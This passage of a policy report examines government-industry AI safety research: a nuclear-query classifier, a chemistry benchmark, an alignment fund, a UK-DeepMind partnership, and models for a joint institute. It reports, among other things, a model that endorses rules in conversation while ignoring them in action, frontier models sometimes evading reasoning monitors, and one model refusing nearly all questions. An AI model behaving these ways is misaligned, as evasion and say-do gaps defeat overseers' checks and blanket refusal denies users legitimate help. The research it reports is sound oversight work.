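| DualChem | Knowledge of risks and the choice of subject | Question writing and model testing | A benchmark of 600 questions |
| Alignment Project | Money, organisation and scientific advice | Money and computing power | 60 grants and some early findings |
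| UK AISI and Google DeepMind | Research staff | Models, data and research staff | Unclear |

### A filter for questions about nuclear weapons

In April 2024 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, began testing whether Claude reveals nuclear secrets. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. Six months into that work, President Biden asked the department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

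NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read. They used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless much as a spam filter sorts email.

To test the classifier, NNSA could not share classified examples, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used sample prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked the labels. Anthropic then made improvements and repeated the process.

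Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, since the missed ones made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the total. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. With the same 95% interval as for the cyber tests, zero false alarms in 80 harmless prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4.6%.

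Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter, because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose Claude has 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects and ten of them are dangerous. The classifier would probably catch nine or all ten. If it also flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

The 94.8% may also be too high. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the artificial prompts to both train and test the classifier. If any prompt was used for both, the test partly measured how well the classifier had memorised its training prompts.

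Anthropic has since run the classifier on a share of real conversations, where it did raise false alarms. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second program, which analyses several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was on. Anthropic says the classifier works well in practice but gives no error rates for real conversations.

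Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, has a background in nuclear safety. She regards the whole exercise as security theatre, according to the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*. She argues that if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets in training, the classifier has nothing to protect.

She is right that a filter cannot withhold knowledge the model doesn't have. But a model might still help somebody by explaining and combining public information, and the classifier can alert Anthropic to a user who is trying to build a weapon, whether or not Claude could help. NNSA's year of testing should have shown how much Claude knows, but the public accounts don't include those findings.

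Outsiders can't repeat the test, for the good reason that anyone who had the list of warning signs could learn to avoid them. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the other members of the Frontier Model Forum so they could build similar filters with NNSA. Such a filter only helps a company that runs its own model, because people who download a model's weights can leave the filter out.

### DualChem and the contract behind it

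Scale AI and CAISSI released DualChem, a benchmark of dual-use chemistry questions, in October 2026. A question about how to synthesise a protein, for example, is dual-use because the same process can make a useful or a dangerous material. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

FedScoop reports that models generally answered about half of the chemistry questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67%. They were worse at judging how risky a question was, and often disagreed with experts. When they did recognise a possible harmful use, they usually answered anyway.

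Answering is often the right choice, since most people who ask about chemistry mean no harm. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern. Developers can use this finding because a simple count of refusals would miss this fault in how models handle requests.

The accuracy figure is harder to interpret. Scale wanted to learn how much a model could help a novice, which researchers call uplift, but a model's own score doesn't measure that. Researchers would have to give novices a task and compare those who had the model with those who did not. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), another chemistry benchmark, gives a reason for caution because leading models did reasonably well on basic questions about small molecules but struggled with decisions that matter in a real laboratory.

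Scale and CAISI work together under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the type of contract that CAISI later used for its research on enclaves with OpenMined. Congress created these agreements in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986. Both the federal laboratory and its partner can contribute staff, equipment and facilities. The partner can also contribute money, but the laboratory can't pay the partner.

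The law also settles in advance who gets what:

- If the laboratory's staff invent something under the agreement, the partner can choose an exclusive licence for an agreed field of use. The government may still use the invention for free.
- If the partner's staff invent something, the partner can keep it, but normally gives the government a free licence for research and other public purposes.
- The government may not disclose trade secrets or other confidential business information that the partner brings to the work.
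- If the joint work itself produces information of that kind, the laboratory can keep it from the public for up to five years.

The rules on secrecy matter more for DualChem than the rules on inventions, because a benchmark consists mostly of data. The secrecy rules allow a company to share valuable material with officials without losing it to competitors. But the protection lasts five years, and the benchmark may be out of use by the time outsiders can check it.

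For now, people outside the partnership depend on what Scale tells them about DualChem. Scale was more open with its earlier benchmark, *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues), publishing 500 of its 1,010 prompts about threats to national security and public safety. Outsiders can check the published half for mistakes, while the other half stays useful for testing. A small sample of DualChem's less sensitive questions could be published in the same way.

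Two larger American programmes have fewer visible results on frontier safety. The Genesis Mission is mainly about scientific discovery. NIST joined it in August 2026 with two efforts, which its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure will carry out (NIST, 2026). NIST's AI consortium works on measurement, but little of that work is public.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million. Its funders include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the £27 million the fund had reached by February 2026.

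This was a lot of money for the field. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) But the sum is small by the standards of AI companies. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, £27 million is about $36 million, which would pay for roughly ten weeks of OpenAI's search for further incidents involving its agents.

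UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 teams from 42 countries applied and 60 received grants. If the 60 teams shared the whole fund, the average grant was about £450,000. The institute first judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. It then shortlisted 101 applicants and assigned each a research sponsor, who helped improve the proposal. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the final versions.

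The winners include economists at Yale and MIT, who are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read.

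One early result casts doubt on a technique that AI companies use. After training a model on a large amount of general text, a developer can train it on documents about how it should behave before teaching it tasks with worked examples. The developer hopes the model will apply the principles in the documents to situations the examples don't cover.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried this in an invented shipping business. The model had to choose a crew for each voyage, and it could either take the cheapest or follow a charter with seven rules. The experiment went as follows:

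1. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with public weights, on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter.
2. They gave it 8,192 worked examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. The examples therefore fitted either motive.
3. They tested it on voyages where the two motives led to different choices. It followed the charter 90% of the time.
4. They repeated the experiment but changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time.

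The two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally in conversation. An evaluator who only asked them about their values would have noticed no difference, so tests of this sort need to observe what a model does.

The documents were also a weak substitute for examples. In another experiment, the worked examples covered five of the seven rules, and only the documents described the other two. The documents raised the model's compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%, which is still too low for a company to rely on for an important rule.

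Other researchers can check this work because it uses public models, but they can't check whether it applies to the most advanced ones. Baines and colleagues followed the best public description of the technique and expect companies' own methods to differ. The fund offers its researchers money, computing power and advice, but not access to its company backers' training methods. Anthropic or OpenAI could test fairly easily whether the same weakness affects their models and publish the results.

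The fund may not run again soon. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

### UK AISI and Google DeepMind

The research memorandum that UK AISI and Google DeepMind announced on 11 December 2025 provides the access that the Alignment Project lacks. DeepMind promised to share private models, data and ideas, and staff from both organisations are to do research and publish together. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists three research subjects.

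The first research topic is how to monitor a model's written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a person or another program can check this writing for signs that the model is planning something harmful. The second is how models affect users emotionally, since a model can follow its instructions correctly and still be bad for someone's wellbeing. The third is economic effects. Researchers will simulate real work tasks, have experts score them, and sort them by features such as complexity, in the hope of predicting how AI will change employment.

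UK AISI's own announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, lists only reasoning and the economy as initial subjects. Wellbeing may be missing because the announcement is less detailed, or because that research was due to start later.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), a wider agreement announced the same day, promises the institute "priority technical access" to DeepMind's frontier models. It runs for three years but is not legally binding and commits neither side to spend anything. It also covers a possible version of Gemini for government departments, though under its terms taking part will not help or harm DeepMind when it competes for contracts.

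The two organisations had already published together in 2025, when their researchers and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere wrote a paper on monitoring models' reasoning. It argued that the method is promising but fragile, because changes in training could lead models to stop writing down what drives their decisions. The subject has become more urgent now that models like GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade such monitoring.

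Both partners promised joint publications, but neither announcement gave a number or a date. A year later, it is unclear which published research, if any, came out of the memorandum. Outsiders could read any resulting papers, but could not repeat experiments that used DeepMind's private models.

### Would the companies have done the work anyway?

The nuclear classifier is the clearest case of research that a company could not have done alone, even if Khlaaf is right that the classifier achieves little. Anthropic knew how to build classifiers, but it could not legally have obtained NNSA's knowledge of weapons without working with the government.

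DualChem is more doubtful. Scale had already written FORTRESS, which lists only Scale's own staff and research teams as authors. Scale also sells testing systems to companies and governments, so it has a commercial reason to write benchmarks. Other researchers were also studying the subject. *SciHazard* (2026), which covers misuse in 12 scientific fields, cites several earlier benchmarks on dangerous chemistry and other sciences. *onepot-Bench 0* independently found that models are bad at deciding what to refuse. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 refused almost everything, including harmless questions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused almost nothing.

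The government influenced what Scale worked on, because Scale asked which area of national security to start with and officials chose chemistry. CAISSI also gained a test it can use on future models. Scale would probably have written another benchmark without the partnership, but perhaps not this one.

DeepMind was already studying how to monitor reasoning, and had published with UK AISI, before the memorandum. According to its announcement, the wellbeing research also builds on its earlier work. The memorandum may speed this research up or give officials a better view of it, but there is little sign that the research depended on the memorandum.

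The Alignment Project has a stronger claim to have supported research that would not have happened otherwise. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* accepts that companies have no special advantage in many kinds of useful research, and that some ideas don't fit any company's plans. OpenAI was explaining its own donation, so it had a reason to emphasise the need. But the research on documents about good behaviour supports the point, because a company that relies on the technique has less reason to look for its weaknesses and publish them. Some of the other projects would probably have continued in some form without the funding. The Stanford team, for example, had developed its method before it got the grant to test it on a larger scale.

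### Who chooses the questions?

UK AISI set the Alignment Project's two broad questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Applicants proposed their own projects within these limits. This gives companies less control over the subject of the research than a partnership with a single company does.

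The companies that fund the project can still have some influence. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lets each funder review applications and score them by its own criteria before the final decision, but doesn't state how much these scores count. OpenAI says its money did not affect the selection and only allowed more approved projects to go ahead. That is plausible because OpenAI joined after the first round of applications had closed, but Anthropic and Amazon had been funders from the start. Publishing whether and how they scored proposals would show whether a critical project has a fair chance.

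In the nuclear project, NNSA decided what counted as a warning sign, but Anthropic wrote most of the test prompts. NNSA would have learned more by holding back some of its own prompts and testing the finished classifier on them. An enclave like OpenMined's might let NNSA use classified prompts for this.

DeepMind and UK AISI agreed on the research topics, which Isaac and Larter describe as areas where DeepMind's expertise can help. This divides the work sensibly, but it favours topics the company already wants to study. Neither announcement includes research on whether DeepMind's own safety procedures work, which officials might want to know more urgently than how AI will affect the labour market.

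## How could a joint research institute be built?

Most of today's joint projects involve a single company or a temporary fund. A permanent institute could build up staff and equipment and serve the whole industry. Its founders would have to agree on who pays, who governs it, who owns the results, who may publish them and where the staff come from. They would also have to decide whether the institute evaluates its members' products or only does research.

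Four older institutions made these choices in different ways. SEMATECH was a research consortium of American chip makers. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects American nuclear plants for the companies that run them. Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) work for US agencies under long-term contracts. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

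| | SEMATECH in its early years | INPO | FFRDCs | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Members and the Defense Department, about half each | Member companies | Mainly the sponsoring agency | Member states |
| Who governs | Mainly member companies | A board of power company executives | A private operator, under contract to the agency | Member states |
| Who gets the results | Members first, other US companies later | The inspected company; all members get general lessons | The agency | Everyone |
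| Staff | More than half of technical staff on loan from members | About a third of technical staff on loan | Their own | Their own, plus visiting scientists |
| Judges members' products? | No | Yes, it inspects their plants | No members, but can assess products for the agency | No |

### SEMATECH: rivals with the same suppliers

In the 1980s, American chip makers were rapidly losing business to Japanese ones, and the Defense Department worried about relying on foreign chips. Fourteen American companies, including Intel and IBM, formed SEMATECH in 1987 to improve how they made chips. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) puts its budget at roughly $200 million a year, of which the government paid just under half. Members also lent it about 220 of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months each. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and its members could still do their own research.

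Each member owed 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. This favoured large companies. A company with $50 million in chip sales paid 2%, while one with $5 billion paid 0.3%. Small firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers.

Within a few years, SEMATECH shifted from testing new manufacturing methods on its own production lines towards paying equipment makers to build better machines. It spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on these equipment projects in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had abandoned its original purpose. But equipment was probably easier for rivals to work on together, because they could all buy the better machines without showing each other their chip designs.

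Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH led its members to do more research or only to do it more cheaply. Members' total spending should have risen if they joined to fund research that each would otherwise have left to others, and fallen if they joined to avoid repeating each other's work. For example, if 14 companies would each have spent $1 million on the same experiment, doing it once saves $13 million.

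Irwin and Klenow collected the accounts of 71 American chip companies, including six SEMATECH members, from 1970 to 1993. They compared how members' and non-members' research spending, as a share of sales, changed after SEMATECH opened, adjusting for lasting differences between companies, industry-wide changes, each company's age, and its research spending the year before. Membership appeared to reduce research spending by about 1.4% of sales. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so this came to about $300 million a year. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had mostly cut duplication, which they would have had good reason to do without a subsidy.

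This estimate is shaky. The sample omitted eight of the 14 founders, and the companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways the adjustments missed. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, could not reproduce many of the results. One published fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01. When they corrected the errors and added companies and five more years of data, spending still seemed to have fallen somewhat, but with very wide margins of error.

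Flamm and Wang also reject the conclusion about the subsidy. Sharing the early stages of a project can make later private research worthwhile, and society may gain more from an invention than the inventor can charge for it. They are more impressed that the members kept paying, and paid more than before, after federal funding ended in 1996. This shows that the companies found SEMATECH useful, but not that it had needed the subsidy.

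Frontier developers have some suppliers in common. Anthropic and OpenAI have both worked with the testing company Irregular, and both pilots of secure enclaves used Nvidia chips. An institute could develop enclaves for large groups of chips, or better simulated networks for cyber tests, without access to any developer's training methods. Developers would be less willing to share research on training well-behaved models, because those methods are part of what they sell.

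### INPO: inspection by one's peers

American power companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, because they realised that one company's accident could hurt them all. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States has belonged to INPO since, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

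INPO's inspection teams, which include staff from other power companies, visit each plant and compare it with standards that are often stricter than the law. The company receives a written report and a numerical rating, which both sides keep confidential. Members may not use what they learn through INPO to gain a commercial advantage. In 2006, members lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments. Its 2007 budget was $81.6 million, mostly from dues based on each member's number of sites and reactors.

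If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never done this by 2007, but a suspended company would have had trouble getting insurance.

The insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the power companies own together. It checks INPO's reports for anything that might make a plant uninsurable. AM Best, a credit rating agency, says that NEIL provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear power companies. After heavy losses, NEIL can charge each member an extra ten times its annual premium, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed*, although it has never done so. A company that normally pays $5 million a year could therefore owe another $50 million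 because of an accident at another company's plant, so it has good reason to want strict inspections at the other companies' plants.

A public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, enforces the legal minimum. INPO has to make sure the commission learns of any defect that the law requires a plant to report. It also encourages companies to let the commission's staff read their confidential reports at the plant.

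Plants became much more reliable. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. These are INPO's own figures, and they don't separate its influence from the regulator's or the companies'. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, speaking for INPO, gives most of the credit to the companies' teams. INPO had been inspecting plants for more than 20 years when serious damage was found in the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. INPO blamed the damage partly on a weak safety culture.

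What happens to one frontier developer affects the others, but less than it does among nuclear power companies. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and a worse accident could bring strict rules for every developer. But when the government suspended Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's competitors could pick up its customers. Nuclear power companies competed with one another much less when they founded INPO.

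American AI developers also have no joint insurer and no federal regulator that routinely inspects them. Without these, an AI version of INPO could do little to pressure an uncooperative company beyond embarrassing it in front of its peers. Keeping its ratings confidential would be harder to justify too, because no public inspector would be checking the same companies.

Developers could create part of the missing pressure by insuring each other against damage to outsiders, with premiums based on inspections. A company would then pay more if its rivals were careless. But a single huge claim could bankrupt an insurer with only five or six members.

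### FFRDCs: independence from the industry

An FFRDC mainly serves the federal agency that sponsors it. Agreements normally last up to five years, but agencies can keep renewing them, so staff can build expertise over decades. In return, the centre accepts the limits on outside work that the Federation of American Scientists favours, and it does not compete with companies for federal contracts. Companies therefore have less reason to worry that it will use their secrets in a competing product.

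A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) works best when an agency has a lasting need and can supply the material the centre studies. The US government will presumably want independent advice on AI for decades, but it doesn't own the leading models. A new FFRDC would need developers' permission to study them, as CAISI does. Without that permission, it could still work on classified test questions and secure hardware.

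### CERN: expensive machines and open results

European countries founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for universities and small states to build alone. Belfield notes that CERN grew one machine at a time, so governments could judge each accelerator before paying for the next.

CERN's founding convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to publish its results. This openness is easier in particle physics because a newly discovered particle has no immediate military or commercial use, so countries that distrust each other can still work on it together.

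Frontier AI resembles particle physics in cost, but some of its results are unsafe to publish. An institute that trained a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra could not safely release the weights. It could publish many findings about how models behave, especially models that are already public, as in the study of documents about good behaviour. CERN's rules therefore suit an institute that studies existing models better than one that builds more powerful ones.

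### Proposals for new institutions

Belfield proposes a joint training project for companies, the United States and its allies, based on the F-35 fighter programme. The allies share the F-35 programme's costs, and a country's access depends partly on how much it contributes. He concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. In the AI project, the partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one computing centre and train one model, then expand only if that went well.

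Belfield considers making decisions by unanimity, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted by contribution. Each could cause deadlock or let the other countries outvote the US, so he expects the US government to decide after consulting its partners, who could still object or withdraw their money.

The best objection is that more partners mean more chances for spies. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen. Belfield replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that the computers would be on American soil under American guard. This arrangement might well prevent theft, but the allies would be paying for a project they neither host nor control. Belfield ranks the joint project above purely corporate and national ones for safety and legitimacy, but last for feasibility.

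Proposals for a "CERN for AI" differ in whether the institute would build frontier models or only do safety research. According to Belfield, the European Commission was reportedly considering a CERN-inspired plan in 2024 to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. He objects that frontier AI is too useful to armies and spies for CERN's kind of openness. Supporters can reasonably reply that an institute limited to safety research could publish most of its work, but it would still need access to private models to test whether its methods work on the best ones.

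Gekker and colleagues propose a narrower arrangement, in which AI companies would do sensitive work in secure computing centres provided through partnerships with the US government. The first partner would be the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories already protect nuclear materials and secrets. Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach level 4 of RAND's five-level security scale in two to three years with their own money. Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states, would take at least five years and need government help. Companies have too little reason to pay for it themselves, because each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last and the public gets much of the benefit.

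A long-term joint institute has to survive elections and changes in company strategy. Gekker and colleagues therefore recommend multi-year funding and bipartisan support. They also suggest that a joint board of government officials and company representatives could arrange independent audits, so that neither side dominates.

Many AI researchers would dislike working in secure government rooms, which Belfield describes as windowless, cramped and often stuffy. Staff may have to leave their phones outside and do without tools like Slack, and foreign citizens may not be allowed in. Belfield expects these restrictions to slow research and drive people away. Gekker and colleagues suggest setting the same minimum security requirements for every developer, so that no company loses staff to a less careful American rival. Researchers could still go abroad or leave the field, so it would be sensible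 to impose the restrictions of secure rooms only on work that exposes model weights or classified material.

### What antitrust law allows

Competition law limits what rivals can do together, because a research partnership can become a cartel. Congress reduced the legal risk of joint research with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. The law requires courts to weigh a joint research project's benefits against its harm to competition, rather than treat it as automatically illegal. If the partners have registered the project, a competitor who successfully sues them over it can recover only its actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount.

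The law does not protect agreements on prices, or exchanges of sales information that the research doesn't require. Developers could therefore share a method for detecting sabotage by a model, but not their customer lists. An agreement to hold back new models until a joint institute approved them would be much riskier, because it would limit what customers can buy. If public safety requires a delay, it is better for the government to order it under a clear law than for the companies to arrange it among themselves.

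Flamm and Wang explain that, in economic theory, companies that decide jointly how much to spend on research tend to spend more than they would separately if the results also help their rivals, and less if each company keeps the benefits to itself. Cooperation should therefore increase research on safety methods that anyone can copy. But companies might use a joint institute as an excuse to cut their own safety teams. SEMATECH let members do as much research as they liked outside it, and an AI institute could go further by requiring members to keep up their own spending.

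A joint institute can also disadvantage companies outside it. SEMATECH at first made equipment makers wait a year before selling non-members any machines developed with its help. It suspended the rule in 1991 after fierce criticism, though members kept the right to buy such machines several months early. An AI institute would have even less reason to give its members a head start, since a safety tool does more good when every developer has it. It could give away its tools and publish its methods while keeping the test questions secret.

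### Who could block an unwelcome study?

In an example with invented figures, an institute has a budget of $200 million a year. The state pays $100 million, and five developers pay the rest through a levy of 0.1% on their combined AI revenue of $100 billion.

| Member | AI revenue | Payment | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | – | $100 million | 50% |
| Developer A | $50 billion | $50 million | 25% |
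| Developer B | $25 billion | $25 million | 12.5% |
| Developer C | $15 billion | $15 million | 7.5% |
| Developer D | $6 billion | $6 million | 3% |
| Developer E | $4 billion | $4 million | 2% |

The institute's scientists want to study whether A's monitoring system would detect a misbehaving model, but A would prefer that they didn't. Suppose the study needs a majority of the board's votes, which are allocated either in proportion to members' payments or one per member.

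| Who votes against | Votes in proportion to payments | One vote each |
|---|---|---|
| A | Approved, 75% to 25% | Approved, 5 to 1 |
| A, D and E | Approved, 70% to 30% | Blocked, 3 to 3 |
| All five developers | Blocked, 50% to 50% | Blocked, 1 to 5 |
| Government | Blocked, 50% to 50% | Approved, 5 to 1 |

If each member has one vote, A needs only two allies to block the study. D and E, which together pay just 5% of the budget, might help A because they fear being studied next. Weighted votes prevent this, since the government and any one developer can approve the study. However, weighted votes also let the government alone block any study, including one showing that its own classified benchmark is faulty.

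Under a better rule, a scientific director would choose the studies, and each would go ahead unless at least two-thirds of the weighted votes were against it. Neither the government nor the five developers together could then stop a study, because each side has only half the votes. The government could still stop one with A's help, which is a concern if A is also one of its main suppliers. The board should have to publish its reasons whenever it stops a study.

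A could also threaten to leave if it disliked the research. SEMATECH's members could leave with two years' notice. If the state has promised a fixed $100 million, A's departure cuts the budget to $150 million. If the state only matches what developers pay, it cuts its own share by $50 million too, so the institute loses twice as much and its budget falls to $100 million. A levy required by law would remove the threat, because A would have to pay either way.

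A could pay the levy and still refuse to let the scientists see its monitoring system, so the law that creates the levy would have to require access too. The law should also stop A from suppressing the finished study. A could have 30 days to correct errors and point out trade secrets, and an independent official could decide what the institute must remove.

The institute could borrow engineers from developers, as SEMATECH and INPO did, but engineers from A or its rivals should not work on this study. For the same reason, the institute should not decide whether a member's model is safe to release. Its engineers would be judging their employers or their employers' competitors, and developers would become more guarded about what they shared. The institute could instead develop the tests and give them to a government laboratory that has no members to please.

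## Are the government institutes strong and independent enough?

A government laboratory doesn't have to please member companies, but it needs developers to give it access to their models and politicians to fund it. In 2026 the American centre lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish. Its British counterpart also has no power to compel anyone, but it kept publishing critical results.

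### Money, staff and legal powers

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also has a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. On that basis, UK AISI has almost six times as much.

UK AISI's funding is usually given as £66 million a year. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its alignment grant, that is about $88 million, which is 8.8 times $10 million and 5.9 times $15 million. Both comparisons are therefore roughly consistent with the £66 million figure, though the journalists may have started from it.

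The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer, so it has up to twice as much money per employee. Its website still lists "over 30 technical staff", but that number dates from May 2024. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials as well as engineers.

| Body | Budget | Legal basis | Access to unreleased models | Publishing |
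|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year | No statute of its own | Yes, voluntary | Regular results on named models |
| CAISSI | $10 million a year, plus the loan | No statute of its own | Yes, voluntary | Few model assessments since June 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's | AI Act | Can demand access to investigate, but no routine tests before release | Mainly guidance |
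| Japan's institute | Unclear | Part of a government technology agency | Unclear | Testing guides and joint tests |
| Singapore's institute | S$50 million in total for the university centre that hosts it | Government programme at a university | Unclear; has tested a released Google model in an enclave | Joint tests |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years | Government programme | Unclear | Joint tests |
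| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million in total | Government programme | Unclear | Too new to judge |

The Canadian and Australian figures are the amounts the two governments announced when creating the institutes. Canada's is about US$7 million a year, not far below CAISSI's regular budget, although American companies build far more of the models that need testing.

More money would help CAISI, but it would not make anyone act on its findings. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally required to listen to the centre. CAISI seems to have tested Claude Fable 5 only days before the Commerce Department restricted the model in June, yet the test results had little apparent influence. Instead, the president's advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders fought over the decision.

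Two bills could change this. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allow. A larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Its sponsors had not introduced it by July, and Congress would have to vote separately to provide the money.

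The British institute also has more visible results. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found some too, since developers write these documents and some of its findings may be classified. It employs respected specialists, and it found the serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

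### Two directors gone by July

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that observers attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman then became acting director while remaining director of NIST. In early November the centre still had no permanent leader.

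It was also becoming less open. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. His letter shows that Congress's questions began before August, the date AP gives.

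In August, five Democratic senators complained more broadly about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging whether a model endangers national security, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), they asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days and a public framework that companies and their customers could understand.

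Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August to justify the directors' departures, the missing web page and the ban on publishing. He wrote that Fall had resigned, but also cited public reports that the White House had ousted both directors. When AP asked about the centre in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions.

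### What exactly stopped?

AP reported in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, because at least three pieces of its work appeared after the June order:

- On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is on the American agency's own website as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
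- On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their practices for handling incidents with AI agents, which drew on CAISI's testing experience.
- On 28 October, Scale AI published DualChem. The centre and other government experts had advised on the benchmark's scope and how to categorise its questions, according to Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*.

The last two are advice and methods, not official judgements of a particular company's model. The order seems to have ended the centre's regular reports on how named models perform, except for the Kimi K3 assessment. No report by the centre alone on a named American model seems to have appeared since June.

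Part of CAISI's work on Chinese models is also no longer public. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to test these models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cites reports that the latest published evaluations leave this subject out. The centre may still be doing the tests, but a business choosing a model can't see the results.

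Officials may have allowed the Kimi K3 assessment because it was a joint project and the British could have published it anyway, or because it made American models look strong, but the public accounts don't establish the reason.

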